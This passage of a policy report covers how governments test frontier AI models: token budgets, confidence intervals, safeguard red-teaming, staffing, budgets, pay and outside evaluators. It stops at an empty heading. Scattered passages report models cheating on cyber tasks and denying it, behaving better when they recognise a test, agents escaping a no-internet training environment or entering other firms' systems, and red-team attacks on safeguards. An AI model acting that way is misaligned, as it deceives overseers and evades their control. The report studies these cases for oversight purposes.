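Elicitation can fall short because testers let the model use too few tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write, in each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, studied the effect of this limit on up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, they raised the limit to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, replaced earlier work with a summary when it grew too long, and let the model submit another answer. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without.

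Scores on several test sets, including advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a fixed low budget may miss more of a model's ability with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they used the same simple methods for every task. A determined user could tailor the tools and instructions to one task.

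AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Its score of 3 out of 10 therefore reflects that token budget and those tools, and AISI expects a larger budget to raise it.

AISI also uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks, so that it can compare models over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure it uses to track progress. Ministers need the result at the fixed token budget to judge how fast models are improving, and the result at the largest budget to judge what a well-funded attacker could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets, which would serve both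 purposes. Producing the curve takes a lot of computing power and engineers who can build good tools around a model.

### How many runs are enough?

A model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers repeat the task to estimate how often the model succeeds, but the estimate is very uncertain if they repeat it only a few times.

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. In May AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10. The success rate seems to have doubled, but a 95% confidence interval shows how little ten runs can establish. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. If *p* is the observed success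 rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The table shows the intervals for both checkpoints, followed by what they would be if AISI had found the same success rates in 40 runs of each.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Width of interval |
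|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 30% | 11–60% | 50 points |
| 6 of 10 (May) | 60% | 31–83% | 52 points |
| 12 of 40 (hypothetical) | 30% | 18–45% | 27 points |
| 24 of 40 (hypothetical) | 60% | 45–74% | 29 points |

The two intervals from AISI's tests overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same true success rate. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, so the results also need a direct comparison. By Fisher's exact test, two equally able checkpoints, run ten times each with nine successes in total, would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. These ten runs of each checkpoint therefore cannot establish that the newer one is better at this task.

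The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving its width takes about four times as many runs. With 40 runs of each checkpoint, a gap between scores of 30% and 60% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But 40 runs could use up to 4 billion tokens per checkpoint, which is one reason testers settle for ten runs.

Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is probably better. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI also describes it as much stronger than the earlier checkpoint. Testers should report such supporting results with the headline figure, so that a minister does not take a jump from three successes to six as proof.

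Even if a model fails all ten attempts, the interval for its success rate runs from zero to 28%, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. That assumption failed in AISI's July incident, when one agent left accounts and instructions online and later agents found and used them. To keep runs independent, testers have to reset, between runs, everything an agent could have changed.

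### Comparing the model with people

To interpret a model's success rate on a task, officials need to know how hard the task is. AISI therefore estimates how long each of its shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It can then estimate the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

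In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The measurements of human experts are weaker, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has few timings for those six. To get more, it would have to hire skilled people to work on one problem for a day or longer. AISI also cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

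Testing some promises requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. If a company's threshold is substantial help to someone without scientific training, testers need two groups of such people, one with the model and the other with ordinary sources such as a search engine. Testing the model alone can show whether it knows the answers, but not whether a beginner could follow them. AISI's cyber ranges do not show how much a model helps people either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI did not measure how much the models tested in Zero Energy would help a human attacker.

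### Testing the safeguards

When testers try to get past a model's safeguards, they usually succeed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 unnamed models, and that every model was vulnerable. An official therefore learns more from how much time and skill it took to break a safeguard, and whether the same method works for other dangerous requests, than from whether it can be broken.

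The results of a government test depend on who does the testing. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. Its team included specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, who then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. A team with only one kind of expertise might have reported both flaws as harmless. Early access to the product also helped CAISI understand how the system was built.

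### Reporting to the developer and to ministers

The developer needs the technical details early enough to fix problems before release. This works best if the testers can talk directly to the engineers responsible. OpenAI credits rapid exchanges with both institutes for security improvements in its products. Testers must also protect the details, since a description of how to defeat a safeguard would help an attacker as much as the developer.

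Ministers need a shorter account of what the model can do, how sure the testers are and which decisions the result affects. AISI's findings also reach the public through other parts of government. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy. In advice the NCSC published alongside the result, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh said only the urgency of the advice was new.

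A bank or hospital can use this kind of report to repair its systems whether or not the developer, OpenAI, changes anything after the test.

### Why a result can mislead

Good tests quickly become too easy. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. When one model always passes a test and another always fails, the test shows which is stronger, but not how much more the stronger model could do or whether the next one is better still. Testers call such a test saturated and have to replace it with a harder one.

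Harder cyber tests will need people or software defending the network. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that this realism is now necessary, although such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

Models can also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did so, and that most did not admit it when asked. Cheating can raise a score without any gain in the skill being tested, so somebody has to read the records of what the model did. Reading them can also uncover the testers' own mistakes. In Zero Energy, a faulty setting gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

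A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. It may also mistake real people for part of a test and harm them. AISI's analysis of the July incident was mixed and could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but the open internet access that made AISI's test realistic also let the agents reach real people. Testers have to imitate the outside world convincingly while keeping the model away from it.

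A short period of access makes all of this harder. Testers can run many attempts at once, but half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, and a fault in the set-up can mean starting again. The US arrangement allows 30 days, and a range can take five months to build, so testers must have their tasks, tools and human comparisons ready before access begins.

Even an accurate test result measures capability, while an official has to decide about risk. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model started inside the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not determine whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failures need equally careful interpretation. In April the model did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial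 control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the result provided little evidence about its ability with industrial equipment.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) carries similar caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which remain in place for the public, and although the simulation had automatic protection, no security team was responding to the attack. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many have weaker security than the simulation. His judgement combined the test result with the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves, which AISI could not have got from the model.

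Results from different institutes are also hard to combine because the institutes use different methods. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes. If one institute finds a danger and the other does not, officials may be unable to tell whether the model or the test was different.

### What testing cannot check

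Several of the companies' promises concern their own conduct, and testing a model reveals little about that. A tester can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the company's safety staff warned against releasing it, whether the board heard them, or whether a thief could copy the model's weights from the company's computers. Pozniak and Sania use an earlier list of six capacities for governing AI that separates assessing a system from verifying a developer's claims and from protecting the system against theft or tampering.

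What happened during training is just as hard to see from the finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after an agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had already used AI agents to search its training environments for weaknesses, and the agents had found some in almost every service that still had a connection. OpenAI resumed training in October with internet access blocked. An outside tester who received the model afterwards could have measured its abilities correctly without learning about any of this.

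AISI reports that its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models, so it may see some of this conduct already. But companies give that access voluntarily and can decide what to show.

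## What staff, money and computing power does the work take?

A government that tests frontier models needs people from several professions to work on the same model in the same few weeks. Machine-learning researchers get the model to show its full ability and judge whether a failure comes from the model or from the test. Software engineers build the simulated networks, run the tests and contain the AI agents. Cyber specialists know which steps of an attack slow down a human attacker, and biologists and chemists know which steps towards a weapon a beginner would fail at. Security staff protect unreleased models and the records of how testers beat their safeguards, and they watch the agents during each run. Lawyers negotiate the access agreements, and officials who understand the results turn them into advice before the model's release date.

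The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI, suggests how to divide its staff. Technical research would take 40–60%, and security work such as red-teaming and assessing misuse another 25–35%. Policy and strategy would take 10–15%, and law, procurement, computing and administration 15–20%, so 25–35% of the staff would do neither research nor testing.

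### A staffing estimate

A short calculation can roughly estimate how many evaluators a testing body needs. Every input is an assumption, although the 30 days match the access period in the US arrangement.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Frontier models released each year | 20 |
| Days of testing for each model | 30 |
| Risk areas tested | 3 |
| Evaluators for each risk area | 4 |
| Share of an evaluator's year spent on live tests | Half |

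On average, 1.6 evaluations are under way at any time (20 × 30 ÷ 365). Each one occupies 12 people, so live testing takes about 20 evaluators. Those 20 would have no time for leave, training, research or building the next test. If those activities take up half of each person's year, the body needs about 40 evaluators.

The workload would also sometimes exceed the average. If developers released models at random times, three or more evaluations would overlap about 23% of the time (by the Poisson distribution, which gives the odds of independent events coinciding). Three simultaneous evaluations would need 36 people. A team of 40 could manage that for a few weeks if nearly everyone dropped other work, but a team of 20 would have to shorten the tests or leave out a model. The total rises in proportion to each of the first four inputs, so 60 days of testing would double it.

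These 40 evaluators do not include the security staff, lawyers and officials. IFP, a US think tank that has costed CAISI's work, allows one support post for every six to ten technical staff, which would add four to seven people. AISI has a much higher share of non-technical staff. About 90 of its roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At that ratio, an organisation with 40 evaluators would have about 110 staff. A body that only tested models could probably manage with fewer, because AISI also advises ministers and funds outside research.

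### What the three bodies have

CAISI's head count has to be inferred from AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If AISI still employed about 250 people, CAISI had fewer than 85. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, cites a Commission official's figure of about 145 staff for the whole AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found no clear plan for the office's access to computing power.

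| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Probably fewer than 85 (mid-2026) | About 145 (August 2026) |
| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025); more than 100 on its current web page | No public figure | 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024; most of the 40 or so in the AI safety unit (2026) |
| Annual budget | £66m, before the addition of October 2026 | $10m; about $15m with a loan (fiscal 2026) | No annual figure; €46.5m in funding reported in September 2025 |
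| Computing access | Priority access to public programmes worth over £1.5bn | No public figure | Plans unclear (2026) |

Only one of the European AI Office's six units, the AI safety unit, supervises the most capable models, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The others include units for robotics, health and innovation policy. Reports put the AI safety unit's staff at about 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in late July. The Commission told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The New York Times put the number at about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

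AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would suggest much faster growth, but the existing unit already has about that many people, so the report may describe the same ones. If all 38 were new and had joined that unit, the New York Times would have found nearly twice as many people there two months later.

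By the estimate above, testing alone takes about 40 evaluators, and this unit also has to read companies' safety reports and investigate breaches. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall, as Gardhouse and colleagues report. Eight think tanks later asked for the 36-person team to grow to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Commission has hired more slowly. In November 2025, when the AI Office had just over 125 staff, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more. By August 2026, its staff had grown by about 20.

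### Reconciling the budget figures

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In 2025, the UK government announced £240 million for it, which would last just over three and a half years at that rate. The £240 million is therefore probably a multi-year total that includes the £66 million.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million to AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers, although it specifies three years for a smaller grant to another institute. If the £120 million also covers three years, AISI's budget would rise by £40 million a year to £106 million. If it covers five, the annual budget would rise to £90 million. The Budget separately set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's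 *Budget comments*.

Sources put CAISI's annual funding at $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had for each of the two previous years. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, gave only $10 million a year, which may be because the loan period ended with fiscal 2026 in September.

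Comparisons with Britain also vary because they use different figures for CAISI's funding. AISI's £66 million is $89 million at about $1.35 to the pound. That is almost six times CAISI's funding with the loan, which is the ratio Transformer gives, and nearly nine times its funding without the loan. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

### What a larger CAISI would cost

Proposals for CAISI's annual budget run from $20 million to $155 million, largely because they give it different jobs.

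| Proposal | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, H.R. 9363 | $20m | Roughly the present work, done somewhat better |
| IFP, "limited" version | $26m | Basic evaluations and standards, with little outside engagement |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | Rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155m, plus $155–275m to set up | Testing for catastrophic risks, emergency advice to the President, research and a secure computing facility |
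| IFP, "equipped" version | $84m | Everything related to preparing for advanced AI that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of CAISI |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, sponsor of the House bill | About $100m | CAISI's full mission, without a detailed costing |

The House bill would authorise less than the President requested. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. The bill would only authorise the spending, so even if it passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

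IFP's costing is the most detailed. For the equipped version, it allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running evaluations and following the field, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing technical experts into government. The rest covers leadership, support staff, contracts, computing and overheads. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. At that rate, the 40 evaluators in the estimate above would cost $14 million a year, nearly all of the $15 million that CAISI had in 2026.

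IFP seems too optimistic in assuming that an evaluation, once built, will run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing engineers for other work. The quick saturation of Zero Energy suggests that cybersecurity evaluations, at least, need major updates sooner. If biology tests become outdated as quickly, the largest item in IFP's budget will not shrink after the first few years.

The administration could find some of the money without a new law. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of that between purposes. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off costs, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Neither source gives researchers much reason to believe their jobs will exist in three years, so a regular appropriation would do more to attract them.

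### Pay

Governments have to compete with the companies they examine to hire machine-learning researchers. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay, converted into dollars, for senior technical roles.

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, the non-profit evaluator | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

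The company figures come from pay-reporting websites and leave out shares, so the real gap is larger. The AI Office's pay disadvantage is a little smaller than it looks, because EU staff pay very little tax. But according to Transformer, at least two people left the AI Office in 2025 for AISI, which is also a public employer.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can pay technical staff more than the ordinary civil service salary because it adds a technical allowance. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, lists five levels and puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the lowest level, the base salary is £39,850 and the allowance is £25,150 to £35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the total. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, to a pension. At the top level this adds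 about £21,600, or 15% of the combined salary and allowance.

These offers are still far below what a leading company pays. AISI also attracts staff with unreleased models to work on, freedom from product deadlines, opportunities to publish, and direct influence on government. If developers stopped giving AISI early access, or ministers stopped reading its findings, it would probably find it harder to recruit as well as to test.

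In the United States, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale, at grade GS-15, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP argues that CAISI needs to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this. It could do so through NIST's special posts for senior scientists and specialists, or by hiring in the "excepted service", which lies outside the usual competitive process. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends retention bonuses and direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint a qualified person without ranking every applicant first. A February 2026 Senate bill would widen federal authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

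### Nationality, vetting and speed

Rules on who may apply can shrink the pool of candidates as much as low pay. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute accepts people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors their visas, but staff in other roles have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. It also faces political pressure to balance its hiring across the 27 member states, although the staffing expert András Baneth told Transformer he doubted any formal rule required this.

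Security vetting limits what some foreign recruits can do at first. Everyone at AISI needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and some posts require more. The Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, the next two levels, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California to London can therefore start on unclassified tests soon after arriving, but may have to wait two years to compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. A government needs some cleared specialists already in the country, and borrowing them from defence or intelligence agencies is often the quickest option.

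Hiring speed matters because good candidates have other offers. AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, sets one or two skills tests and holds two to four interviews. Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some applicants have taken other jobs while waiting.

Vacancies at the top of the AI Office lasted much longer. In late 2024, it advertised for a lead scientific adviser to guide its work on testing models. The post was still empty in May 2025, Euronews (2025) reported, and in December. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). The Croatian outlet tportal reported in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* that he had two decades of experience in digital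 policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but no direct background in AI safety. By contrast, within three months of its founding, AISI's predecessor had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*.

### Borrowed staff and short appointments

A government can also borrow staff. AISI takes some people on secondment, which means their employer lends them for a fixed period. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, US agencies can bring in staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. Other federal agencies can send specialists to CAISI while still paying them, or buy evaluations from CAISI. IFP regards all of these as stopgaps that could not sustain even its limited version of CAISI.

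Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A short appointment is a smaller sacrifice for someone who would give up several hundred thousand dollars a year to take it, and a person who has just left a laboratory knows its current methods. But the institute loses continuity. Someone who stays two years may spend the first months learning how the institute works and several more building a cyber range, then leave before the next generation of models needs a harder one. Tours of duty therefore suit researchers better than the engineers who maintain the testing systems or the officials who remember what a company promised.

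### Staff who come from the companies

Both national institutes rely on former employees of the companies they test. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on model alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

Government staff hired from AI companies may still hold shares in a former employer, and those shares could be worth far more than their government salary. They may have friends on the team whose model they are testing, or hope to return to the company later. They could also be biased against a company they left on bad terms, or in favour of their old laboratory's testing methods. Even if their work is fair, a rival company or a hostile politician can use their background to discredit a finding. In April 2026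 the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI after four days, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

The usual argument for hiring from AI labs is that few other people have the skills. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer in 2025 that designing good rules for this technology takes people who know how companies train and deploy models. The AI Office's long search for a scientific adviser is some evidence for this view, although low pay and slow hiring also contributed. A government that excluded everyone who had worked at an AI lab might avoid conflicts of interest but miss a dangerous capability because its testers did not know how to bring it out.

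The case for hiring former laboratory staff is strongest for machine-learning researchers. Cyber specialists can come from intelligence agencies or security companies, biologists from universities and public health bodies, and lawyers from other regulators. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. A government can therefore rely on former laboratory staff only where they are hard to replace, and have people with other backgrounds make the final judgement.

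The institute can reduce the remaining risk with ordinary rules. New staff can declare their shares and sell them or place them in a blind trust, and they can stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two. A second team can repeat an important result. Borrowed staff need the strictest rules, because they may still be on another organisation's payroll and expect to go back. The Senate bill would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows. These rules take up time and leave fewer people available, which affects small teams most. If two of the four people in a risk area have to stand aside from a test, the institute loses half of that team for it.

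### Computing power

In many tests, testers send requests to a model running on its developer's machines, and need their own computers mainly for the simulated networks and for scoring. Other tests require access to the model's weights, so the government has to run the model itself and protect the weights from theft.

IFP sets the computing budget at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $6 million of its $84 million total. That share may be too low for an institute that also tests models at the largest token budgets. IFP also applies the same percentage regardless of which tests CAISI would run.

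AISI has priority access to the UK's AI Research Resource and to a programme for exascale supercomputers, machines that perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. The £1.5 billion in the table is the value of these programmes, which AISI shares with other users, so it should not be added to AISI's £66 million or read as the amount of computing AISI uses. Priority access lets AISI go ahead of other users when a company sends it a model at short notice. The AI Act does not specify how the AI Office should get comparable access, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that commercial cloud services may be unsuitable for stress-testing powerful models with sensitive data.

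Companies can also supply computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models to the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. This saves public money, but if a testing institute depended on such credits, a developer could limit the institute's tests by cutting off the credits.

A secure facility for running models could be small. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier systems, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. The facility would be hard to secure, because a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal the model weights or the classified weapons data used in the tests. The federation's proposal calls for a site cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by the most capable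 states. According to research the proposal cites, no existing data centre or AI company has reached that standard, so the builders would have to develop some of the protection themselves.

Construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan. Until the site was ready, CAISI would borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If the government did not build a secure enough site in time, holding a frontier model's weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, so CAISI would have to skip the tests that need them.

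## Can outside evaluators do the work for governments?

A government that cannot hire enough evaluators can use outside ones. Companies, non-profits and publicly funded research centres could run many of the tests officials need and review many of the AI developers' records. The government would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about a bad result. How useful the findings are to officials depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they are allowed to see and whom they report to.

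### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Developer, and others if it agrees |
| Embedded in the laboratory | Depends on the terms | The developer has to agree | Potentially models in training and in internal use | Depends on the terms |
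| Licensed by a government (US proposal) | Developer | Developer, from the licensed organisations | Records, staff and systems needed for the assessment | Government and developer at the same time |
| Research centre under contract (US proposal) | Government | Government | Models that developers submit for federal review | The agencies that make the decision |

Developers already hire outside organisations to test their models. The developer decides when to hand over a model and for how long, and officials learn the results only if the developer publishes or shares them. The auditors in the Accord would work on similar terms.

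In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see things that someone testing a finished model cannot, such as an agent escaping during training or a safety team's objections to a release. But the promise is voluntary, so the company can refuse an evaluator or end the arrangement. For a government, the most important term is whether the evaluator may tell officials about a danger without the company's permission.

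The other two arrangements give a government more control. It can license auditors and require developers to hire one, or it can pay a research centre to do the work. For frontier AI, both exist mainly as US proposals.

### Skills, pay and speed

Outside organisations employ people whom governments struggle to recruit. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation GovAI, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that expertise and staffing inside government bodies are normally "uncomfortably scarce". Private employers can set their own pay, and METR's base salaries for senior technical roles start above the top of AISI's range. An evaluator with several clients can also keep a virologist busy all year, while a small government team might need one for only a few weeks at a time.

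The sponsors of the Great American AI Act, a draft US law that would license auditors, also expect outsiders to be faster. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can probably change a test or hire an engineer more quickly, but only once there are organisations suited to the work. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that also relies on outside audits. It found that nobody had yet built the system of certified assessors the framework needs. Khan argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

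### Income, access and authority

Five laboratories are also a very small market for evaluators. An evaluator that works for two of them might lose half its income if one ended the contract, and its staff would know that when they wrote a critical report, even if the developer made no threat.

Relying on developers for access creates similar pressure. Without legal backing, an evaluator has to accept the model version, time limit and confidentiality terms that the developer offers, and it may not receive the next model if it publishes an embarrassing finding. AISI depends on developers for access too, but the government funds it whatever it finds. An outside evaluator also has no public authority to delay a release or fine a company, so a finding that the developer ignores may change nothing unless a government receives it and acts.

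Evaluators also differ in how well they contain a dangerous model. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests involving Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models. It is harder to establish who caused an accident when one organisation supplies the model, another writes the instructions and a third controls the network. AISI could trace its own July incident to its internet access and test design because it had run the evaluation itself. That incident also shows that a public body does not necessarily contain models better than a private firm.

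A contract for outside testing has to specify who controls the internet connection, who monitors the test, who may stop it and who warns the owners of an affected system. The parties also need to agree on who investigates an accident. The investigator could be another outside organisation, as when METR examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Research centres as federal assessors

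The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using centres that already work for the US government. The proposal, by Iris Liu, addresses a weakness in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary federal review of new models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard for dangerous cyber capability and also decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the technical knowledge to catch an error.

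Under the plan, the Defense Department would designate some of its Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A centre would assess the model, and federal officials with security clearance would make the final decision.

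Liu takes this division of work from FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. An independent assessor checks a service's security, and a federal agency decides whether to authorise it. The parallel is imperfect, because a cloud company usually hires its own assessor and knows the security requirements in advance. A research centre would not work for the developers it assessed, but those developers could not read the classified standard.

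The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Liu acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Using the centres could also avoid some of the delay in building a new secure site for CAISI.

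Their independence from the government is less certain. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the reviewing agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help a centre start quickly but could make staff reluctant to tell a regular sponsor that its standard is wrong. To reduce this risk, another department could choose the centre, or the centre could send its findings to both Congress and the NSA.

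Time is also limited, because the assessment and the agencies' decision must both fit into the period of at most 30 days before a developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. (Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing these partners, because none exist.) And since the order's review concerns cyber capabilities, officials would not learn from the plan whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer had followed its own safety framework.

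### Checking a company against its own framework

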